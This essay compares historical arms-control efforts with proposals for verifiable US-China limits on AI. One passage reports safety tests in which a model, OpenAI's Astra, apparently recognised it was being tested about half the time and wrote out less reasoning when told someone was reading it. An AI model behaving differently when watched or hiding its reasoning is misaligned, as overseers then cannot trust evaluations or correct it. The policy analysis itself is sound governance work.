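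Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then made the first study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not transform the balance of power in Asia or make China reckless. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises a later paper in which he added that an attack might not eliminate the programme and that China could rebuild. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers rejected "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

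The intelligence behind the idea of a strike had been poor. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and misidentified Baotou as the plant that made it. The bomb used uranium from Lanzhou, a plant they had described as behind schedule, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb's fuel untouched. Seven weeks before the explosion, officials estimated that no test would take place before the end of the year.

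On the day of its nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. No arms limits followed, but the United States came to accept the Chinese bomb and tried to slow its development with trade controls. Burr and Richelson think the test may have hastened the reconciliation between the two countries, because President Nixon believed it required a new approach. The Soviet Union changed its mind about the danger and threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969.

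China kept a small arsenal for decades, but that restraint has ended. American assessments put its stock at about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 in 2025, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). Kennedy's fear was wrong for half a century, and no war was fought over it in that time.

### The test ban and the missile agreements

The treaty that Harriman did bring home from Moscow came after the Soviet Union had broken an informal halt to nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Less than two years later, and nine months after the Cuban crisis, the three governments signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

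Washington and Moscow wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Moscow would accept at most three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. So they left underground tests out of the treaty and, as Aditya Sinha notes in The New Indian Express, banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. In June he told the British prime minister that America would have to resume testing once China tested. China and France refused to sign the treaty. When China did test, Washington quietly dropped the warning about resuming tests too, and the treaty survived.

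Limits on the weapons themselves took nine more years. In 1963 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. It then stopped adding land-based ones, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook it. Leaders on both sides had to abandon earlier positions. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defence because he saw defence as moral. Nixon campaigned in 1968 on restoring "clear-cut" military superiority, but within days of taking office he said he preferred the word "sufficiency".

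In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). An interim agreement froze launchers for land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launchers at 710 and 950 respectively. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites with 100 interceptors at each.

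Washington accepted the smaller numbers because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile, which the deal did not restrict. The Soviet Union was also the only side still building large numbers of launchers. If either side built a missile shield, the other would buy more missiles to get through it, and both would have spent a great deal without becoming safer. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002.

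### Parity, fear, money or a way to count?

The cases compare as follows.

| | What leaders declared | How the rival answered | Limits that followed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1914 | Britain would keep its superiority at sea | Germany kept building and refused a pause | None | Germany would not accept second place, and Britain would accept nothing less than first |
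| Washington treaty, 1922 | The United States would have a navy second to none | Japan and Britain planned new ships | 5:5:3 in capital ships, until 1936 | Cost, and a ban on new bases that protected Japan |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | America would keep its bombs until controls worked | Moscow demanded disarmament first and built a bomb | None | Neither side would go first |
| China's bomb, 1963–64 | Kennedy privately called it intolerable | China tested, then promised no first use | None | Washington decided that a strike was worse than the bomb |
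| Test ban, 1963 | Each side refused the other's number of inspections | Both dropped underground tests from the deal | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Fear after Cuba, fallout, and detection from afar |
| SALT and ABM, 1972 | Nixon had promised superiority | The Soviet Union overtook America in launchers | Caps on launchers and missile defences | Rough parity, cost and satellites |

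Some of these refusals made rivals more determined. Churchill's two-for-one pledge made the Kaiser more stubborn, and American nuclear threats helped to persuade Mao that he needed a bomb. Leaders later abandoned other refusals, including Kennedy's "intolerable" and Nixon's "clear-cut" superiority. In the most striking retreat, Britain conceded full naval equality to the United States a few years after refusing to let Germany reach two-thirds of its strength. The United States was richer, so Britain could not outbuild it, and few people in London expected to fight it. How determined a country was to stay ahead depended on which rival was catching up and how much it would cost to stop it.

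Leaders mostly dropped a refusal when enforcing it became hopeless or too dangerous, and seldom because the rival persuaded them. A refusal did the most harm while the weaker side still thought it could catch up.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson compares the present with the four years of American atomic monopoly, an analogy he calls "admittedly imperfect". The Cold War agreements came late, he writes, because the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. But he thinks China needs to negotiate now because it is behind, and therefore exposed to an American attack. He suggests that Beijing might otherwise act first, for example by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports to gain control of the island's chip industry.

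One weakness in the argument is that the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and it responded by building a bomb. Ferguson stresses Truman's restraint, which he doesn't see in Washington today. Its absence gives China more reason to want a deal, but also makes a deal harder for China to trust.

Japan is a better precedent for Ferguson's hope, since it signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 from a weaker position. But Japan's leaders expected to fall further behind if the race continued, while Stalin expected to catch up. A country that is behind will probably settle early only if it expects the gap to grow. China's best released models are months behind America's, so its leaders have more reason to expect to catch up, as Stalin did, although the chip shortage might change their minds.

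Parity between the United States and the Soviet Union made the 1972 arms control agreements easier to reach, but rivals have also reached agreements without it. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons when it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and Japan agreed in 1922 to limit its capital ships to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage.

Frightening crises don't reliably lead to agreement either. The test ban came shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, but Haldane's mission failed shortly after a war scare over Morocco in 1911, and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 led to no arms agreement. Fear of the weapons or of losing control seems to make agreement more likely, while fear of the rival alone tends to lead to more weapons.

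Exhaustion helped bring about the Washington naval treaty of 1922 and, to some extent, the US-Soviet arms agreements of 1972. It was not enough in Germany before the First World War, where the government struggled to pay for its ships but Tirpitz could still block a deal with Britain.

The most consistent pattern is that all three successful agreements limited things each side could already observe: battleships, explosions in the open air, and missile silos visible to satellites. The Baruch Plan, which failed, needed a system of control that did not yet exist. Being able to count weapons was not enough, since the Anglo-German naval race produced no agreement even though anybody could count German battleships. The three successes strongly suggest that agreement requires limits each side can observe, but they are too few to establish it as a rule.

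Limits also moved the competition into areas they didn't cover. After the Washington treaty the navies built cruisers, after the test ban the superpowers tested underground, and after SALT they put more warheads on each missile. A cap on the computing power used to train AI would have the same weakness.

### Do arms races lead to war?

A failed negotiation would be much more alarming if arms races usually ended in war. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made the First World War "inevitable". History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* gives the 1930s as a counterexample, when the democracies' mistake was to arm too little against Hitler.

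Political scientists have tried to answer this by counting how many disputes became wars. Miller (2025) collects the main results in a lesson for students. In 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

Paul Diehl replied in 1983 that much of Wallace's result came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries, so one large war could count as evidence many times. Wallace's index could also register an arms race when only one side was arming, and other researchers could not reproduce the index. In Diehl's own sample of 86 disputes, about a quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with roughly one in eight of the rest. The first group included only three wars, so the difference could easily have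 been chance.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) used a larger sample and found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation to war across several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars hardly changed the result. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 others (8%). Diehl's raw percentages were similar, but he couldn't establish a difference, mainly because he had too few cases.

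All these studies begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that deterred a dispute from starting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by first identifying arms races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, then checking what followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the idea that building up keeps the peace. In Miller's own newer data, 20 of 95 confrontations after a mutual build-up became wars (21%), compared with 180 of 2,229 others (8%). These rates are similar to Sample's, but Miller is still refining the measure and warns against using it uncritically.

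Confrontations that follow an arms race are probably about two or three times as likely to turn into wars as others. Part of the difference is surely because countries that expect to fight buy weapons. Gibler and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of the arms race itself and still found a link, but no statistical model can fully remove the effect of hostility, which leads to both arms races and wars. Even after a build-up, roughly three-quarters or more of confrontations ended without war in every study except Wallace's. None of these studies measured whether arms races made agreements more or less likely.

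### Where AI is different

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, accepts that the comparison with nuclear arms control "has some merit" but argues that AI needs a different approach. His first reason, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), is that algorithms are harder to count than missiles. Amodei offers SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but Sinha similarly objects that nobody can measure that speed from outside a data centre.

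AI developers also depend less on governments than the builders of dreadnoughts did. Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts and lobbied hard for orders, but governments were almost their only customers, so a government could end the race by ceasing to buy. AI companies sell worldwide, so Washington would have to restrain firms that get most of their income elsewhere. Ferguson compares the AI companies to the mafia families in *The Godfather* and wants them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

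AI's civilian uses make a pause expensive, because it would mean giving up revenue and leaving costly equipment idle. Battleships earned nothing, so Churchill calculated in 1913 that a one-year pause in building them would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million. Ferguson expects companies to invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion in AI over five years. Financial exhaustion, which helped bring about agreement in 1922, will therefore push rivals towards a deal only if that investment goes bad. Civilian uses also make it harder to define what a limit should cover. Inspectors have long experience of telling nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but, as Sullivan says, the same AI model can help a scientist or help someone kill.

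AI also moves much faster than diplomacy. A battleship took years to build, so Japan's two years' notice in 1934 gave its rivals time to respond. In AI, several generations of models can appear in two years. Sullivan recalls that the 2024 statement with China on keeping AI out of nuclear decisions took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone disagrees with it.

Copying shortens a country's lead and makes an agreement easier for outsiders to undermine. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and any country that wanted to end it needed uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its hacking model, Claude Mythos, within six to 18 months. Once a model's weights are public, no government can recall them. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore do less to stop third parties than the test ban, which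 did not stop France or China.

The last difference, that AI could harm the country that builds it, favours agreement. German battleships threatened Britain but not Germany, whereas an AI system that escapes its developers' control could do damage at home, so even a government sure of winning the race would have a reason to slow down. Fallout from nuclear tests drifted over the testing countries' own people, which was one reason the test ban succeeded. But the ban only moved the tests underground. The fallout largely stopped, while the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments could make a similar bargain over AI by restricting the release of dangerous models while companies kept building stronger ones in private. That would protect the public from criminals using those models, but it would do little about the risk of a company losing control of one.

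## What would make a promise of restraint believable and checkable?

A deal to limit AI would need two promises. The leading side would have to promise not to use its lead to destroy its rival, and both sides would have to promise not to build beyond some limit. Inspectors can't check the first promise because it depends on what a government will want years from now. They could check the second by examining existing chips, buildings and training runs, so the main difficulty is letting a rival look at them.

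### Paying to be believed

Patell and Guest examine the first promise, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A government that planned to trample its rivals would make the same friendly speeches as one that didn't, so speeches alone prove little. Costs can make a promise more believable, and Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the government incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

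| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | A vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Researchers' time spent on making AI systems follow written rules about sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Funding the same research in future years |
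| Reducible cost | Now, but it can earn some of the money back | Bomb shelters, which repay their cost only in a war | AI chips held by a third country, which keeps them if America breaks its promise |

Sunk and installment costs are nearly useless as signals of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost America 8, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rival. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint. A restrained government would pay up to 8 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 58, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. An aggressive government would therefore send any signal that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it.

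Tying hands can work because the government faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. In the model, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, which is 50. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so the rival would not need to know whether its opponent was aggressive. But ordinary audience costs, the political penalties leaders face for backing out of public commitments, are probably far smaller than 50.

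Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make a promise of restraint harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. A law worded like a 2014 bill might not cover an attack with AI-designed weapons. That bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such an attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Existing exceptions for covert action might also let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

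America could make its promise more believable through reducible costs, which don't depend on voters or Congress. For example, it could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This resembles Plan A's foreign data centres, except that only the stronger side has to put up collateral.

A shift in power can make losing collateral a smaller penalty. Collateral worth 10% of the American economy today would be worth only 1% of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest therefore suggest deposits that grow over time, or assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country strong enough to overpower its rival might also be able to take its collateral back, although it would have to strike the rival and whoever holds the collateral at the same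 time.

A government's aims can change too, so appointing officials with a long record of restraint reassures a rival only while they hold office. Regular talks help a little by giving the rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want.

### Taking the option away

A more ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make it impossible for America to trample on other countries' sovereignty. America could build AI systems that refuse to help it do so, even when the government orders them to. It could also build "active shields", weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked.

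Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse prohibited requests reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so a rival would have to check that the model in use was still the one it had inspected. An obedient, harmless-looking model might invent a weapon that needs no AI, or help build a successor without the same guarantee of refusal. Ensuring that every successor kept the guarantee would be harder still, and could stop developers from correcting a model that turned out to have bad goals.

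Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, since a rival would otherwise fear the remaining weapons. They would also need to identify correctly who had started a war, even though both sides would have reason to deceive them. A missile that switches itself off over a certain country is simpler, because it only needs to detect its location.

A punishment that starts automatically falls between a penalty and a guarantee. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar mechanism for AI might cut the power to military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. Nobody would need the courage to punish a superpower, but a false alarm could disarm an innocent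 country.

Patell and Guest conclude that many measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough even in the hardest case, in which rivals are certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. The task is much easier if rivals are uncertain. In the earlier example, a rival attacked once it put the chance of trampling above about 44%, and it arrived at 51% by giving each of three beliefs an 80% chance of being true. If American measures lowered only the chance it gave the last belief, that America would want to trample, from 80% to 65%, the overall chance would fall to about 42% and the rival would hold back. The measures might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

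The uncertain case is much closer to today's situation, so imperfect measures seem worth trying, though some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons might reassure Beijing about how America would use them, but also convince it that the weapons would soon exist.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that the United States assure China it won't use AI to stir up dissent there and weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. A promise not to invade would not reassure a Chinese leader whose main worry was losing control at home.

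### When inspection works too well

The second promise, to stay below a limit, looks easier because a country can let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the point that if inspectors can detect cheating quickly, fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why countries so seldom limit their weapons.

Inspections may reveal too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to make one side's conduct visible enough to satisfy its rival without making that side easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

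In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal saves an amount *S* that the two would otherwise waste on weapons or war, and the watching state can use this saving to reward good behaviour. Each round, cheating costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught. The watcher detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and *d* is the value of a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now. A deal can hold if

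*d*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *d*λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. Let *S* be 10, λ be 0.1, *G* be 80 and *k* be 1, with *d* close enough to 1 to ignore. The expected gain is then 7, and the watcher must detect at least two-thirds of attempts. If spies and satellites already detect that many, the deal needs no inspectors.

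If they don't, inspectors might raise detection to 100%. A reward of 7 would then keep the watched state honest, leaving 3 of the saving for the watcher. But if the inspectors' reports also made an attack worth 4 more to the watcher than before, the watcher would do better to attack than to keep the deal. The watched state would foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

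After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Inspectors could therefore never show convincingly that his weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain feared that they would expose its own military weaknesses. States could still agree to limit capital ships because spies could count them. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

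These cases make the theory persuasive and help explain why earlier arms agreements mostly limited things that rivals could already see. Political change may sometimes ease the trade-off. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. A change of government may therefore create an opening for a new promise, even though it makes old ones harder to believe.

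### A limit that nobody checked

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little more of the United States.

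The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

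For verification, biology resembles AI more than missiles do, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon and looks the same from a satellite. A country that kept its promise also had no good way to prove it. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. If that was right, the plan failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests.

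### Chips and data centres

The most detailed plan for checking a limit on AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would let people keep using today's AI but stop developers from building much more capable systems, possibly for decades.

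Their plan begins with hardware because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, informers, spying and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building.

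Large data centres are hard to hide, so a country that wanted to cheat would more likely leave some chips out of its declaration, buy smuggled ones, or spread its chips among many small sites. The plan must therefore cover small sites and undeclared chips as well as large data centres. It also has to cover other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

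A full register of data centres would also be a list of targets. It would show how much computing power each country had, where its army and intelligence agencies kept their share, and which sites mattered most. A country that feared sabotage might reasonably refuse to provide the register. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up America's lead, but they think an uncontrolled race would be worse.

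### Large training runs

The next step is to check what the chips are doing. The proposed treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as many operations.

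A low ceiling leaves a margin for improvements in algorithms, but it makes cheating harder to spot. If an H100 does about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hidden group of 250 chips could get there in three months. At the treaty's prices, those 250 chips would cost roughly $8 million, far less than the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the American smuggling case.

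GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a much higher shared limit, in the range of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, partly because a Chinese framework and a draft American law already use similar figures. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over three months would take about 25,000 chips and as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find a run that size far more easily, but the limit would allow models that MIRI considers too dangerous.

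Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. A cheat could disguise training as use or split a large run into several small ones. Modern methods make training harder to distinguish from use, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers. Scher and colleagues would eventually like tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report what the chips are doing. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access, which could expose a company's methods and its customers' data.

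Their treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could defeat any limit on computation. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a new algorithm can start as a few pages of mathematics, and looking for it would mean watching what scientists read, write and say to one another.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some of the information needed to check a promise of restraint is visible only to people inside the laboratory. Amodei calls embedding evaluators there the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They would examine training methods as well as finished models.

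That access matters because evaluators learn less from testing a finished model than they used to. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour may have been only a response to being tested. Astra also wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

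Evaluators also need some power to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Aditya Sinha adds, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic would invite its own examiners and keep a narrow power to redact their reports. David Sacks has pointed out that METR, the nonprofit Amodei gives as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

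A company could evade its evaluators by moving work to a team they never meet or by redacting the important parts. A law could fix some of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November.

In an agreement with China, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit to check compliance. It would want to place inspectors of its own choosing inside American companies, and Washington would want the same in China. These inspectors would see training methods that a rival could copy within weeks. Of all the ways to check a limit on AI, this kind of inspection reveals the most about compliance, but it also exposes the most secrets.

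### How fast AI improves AI

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's proposal for global coordination has four levels, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with a full pause. The third level, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, may be the hardest to check because nobody can measure that speed from outside.

METR has tried to measure the speed of AI progress from inside Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, its study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

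This is progress towards a measurement, but a rival government could not rely on it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR used Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that nobody else can see. Critics complained about heavy redactions. Some also attributed the improvement to rapidly growing spending on computing power, while METR said it could rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the missing data.

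A speed limit might instead apply to the inputs to AI research, such as computing power for experiments or the share of the work that AI does. Amodei concedes that companies could game such limits. They could relabel experiments as customer service or have a human approve every decision without reading it. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wants companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated. That would be a useful start, but a limit would still have to be set. The researcher Boaz Barak's plan for keeping control of AI depends on limiting how fast the technology advances, but he has no good method for choosing the limit. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

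Amodei has suggested a way around the measurement problem. He told CBS that evaluators could say how fast a pace they can keep up with, according to *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙. A company might then have to wait for their approval before starting its next model, so nobody would need to calculate a rate. A rival would only have to check whether the company had waited.

Among the other levels, the more ambitious ones are not always harder to verify. A full pause would require the greatest sacrifice but, at least for large projects, would be easier to check than a speed limit, because any big training run would break it. The bioweapons ban would be hard to check because the work could fit in a small laboratory. But neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so each has its own reason to stop its companies' models from helping them. That makes the ban a sensible place to begin,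 although the Soviet case shows why neither government should assume that the other's army will keep it.

### "We can't verify"

Limits on very large training runs would be easier to verify than limits on the rate of self-improvement or on small secret projects, because very large runs need thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of power. David Sacks thinks no agreement with China could work. In September he told Fox News that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. He is close to right about self-improvement and small secret projects, but his claim is too strong for very large training runs.

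It also sets too high a standard, because a deal can work without certain detection. The chance of detection only has to be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. In the example above, that chance was two-thirds. Several weak checks can reach it together. If sales records, power monitoring and informers would each detect cheating 40% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it 78% of the time. In practice the failures would overlap, since a government that hides chips will hide them from all three, so the combined chance would be lower.

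Cold War governments did not start with the means to verify everything they later agreed to. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, but doubts about measuring the tests helped delay its ratification for 16 years. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Brundage and Werner suggest this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. Two governments could try out monitoring equipment in each country, at one ordinary data centre with no secrets inside, before either had to agree to a limit.

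The best recent technical work does not fully support either Sacks or the optimists. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. Patell and Guest describe the technology for checking what a model can do as fairly new, and the hardware that could enforce limits on a chip may take several years to develop. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked their government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The request suggests that these tools are not ready.

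A different objection is that governments may not act on the violations they detect. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The missile treaty with Russia gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but left it only in 2019. In AI, five years would be long enough for the side that cheats to win. Inspectors would therefore need to report to someone who could impose, within weeks, a penalty both sides had already agreed on.

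Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open in principle to an agreement before the details of enforcing one matter, so better verification equipment would not help governments that do not want a deal. But if they wait until they want one to develop the equipment, they could miss the opportunity. If Washington and Beijing decided after a serious accident that they wanted a limit, they would at first have to rely on inspectors with access to data centers, because chips that can report on their own use would still be years away.

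## What cooperation has survived between the United States, China and the AI companies?

The United States and China have agreed several times since 2024 to talk about AI or to keep people in control of it. They did so while the US government was tightening its chip controls and promising to stay ahead. None of the agreements limits how capable an AI system may become. AI companies have also promised restraint, and rivals have copied at least one of those promises.

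### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's account included the same point. The promise is probably easy to keep, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, but it is the clearest limit on the use of AI that both governments have published.

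President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing also uses. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two sides' accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by it. On AI, the visit resulted in a promise of further talks. Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

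Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If rivals treat an offer to talk as weakness, neither side will want to make the first offer.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng still discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. At the White House, Xi said that AI must always develop under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

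Each government published its own text afterwards. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
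| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using its own term. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported.

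### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

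Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. No report of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. If officials met separately, they have not published what they discussed.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about their scope or when negotiations would start. This was still a change from September, when he had said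 there would be no brakes.

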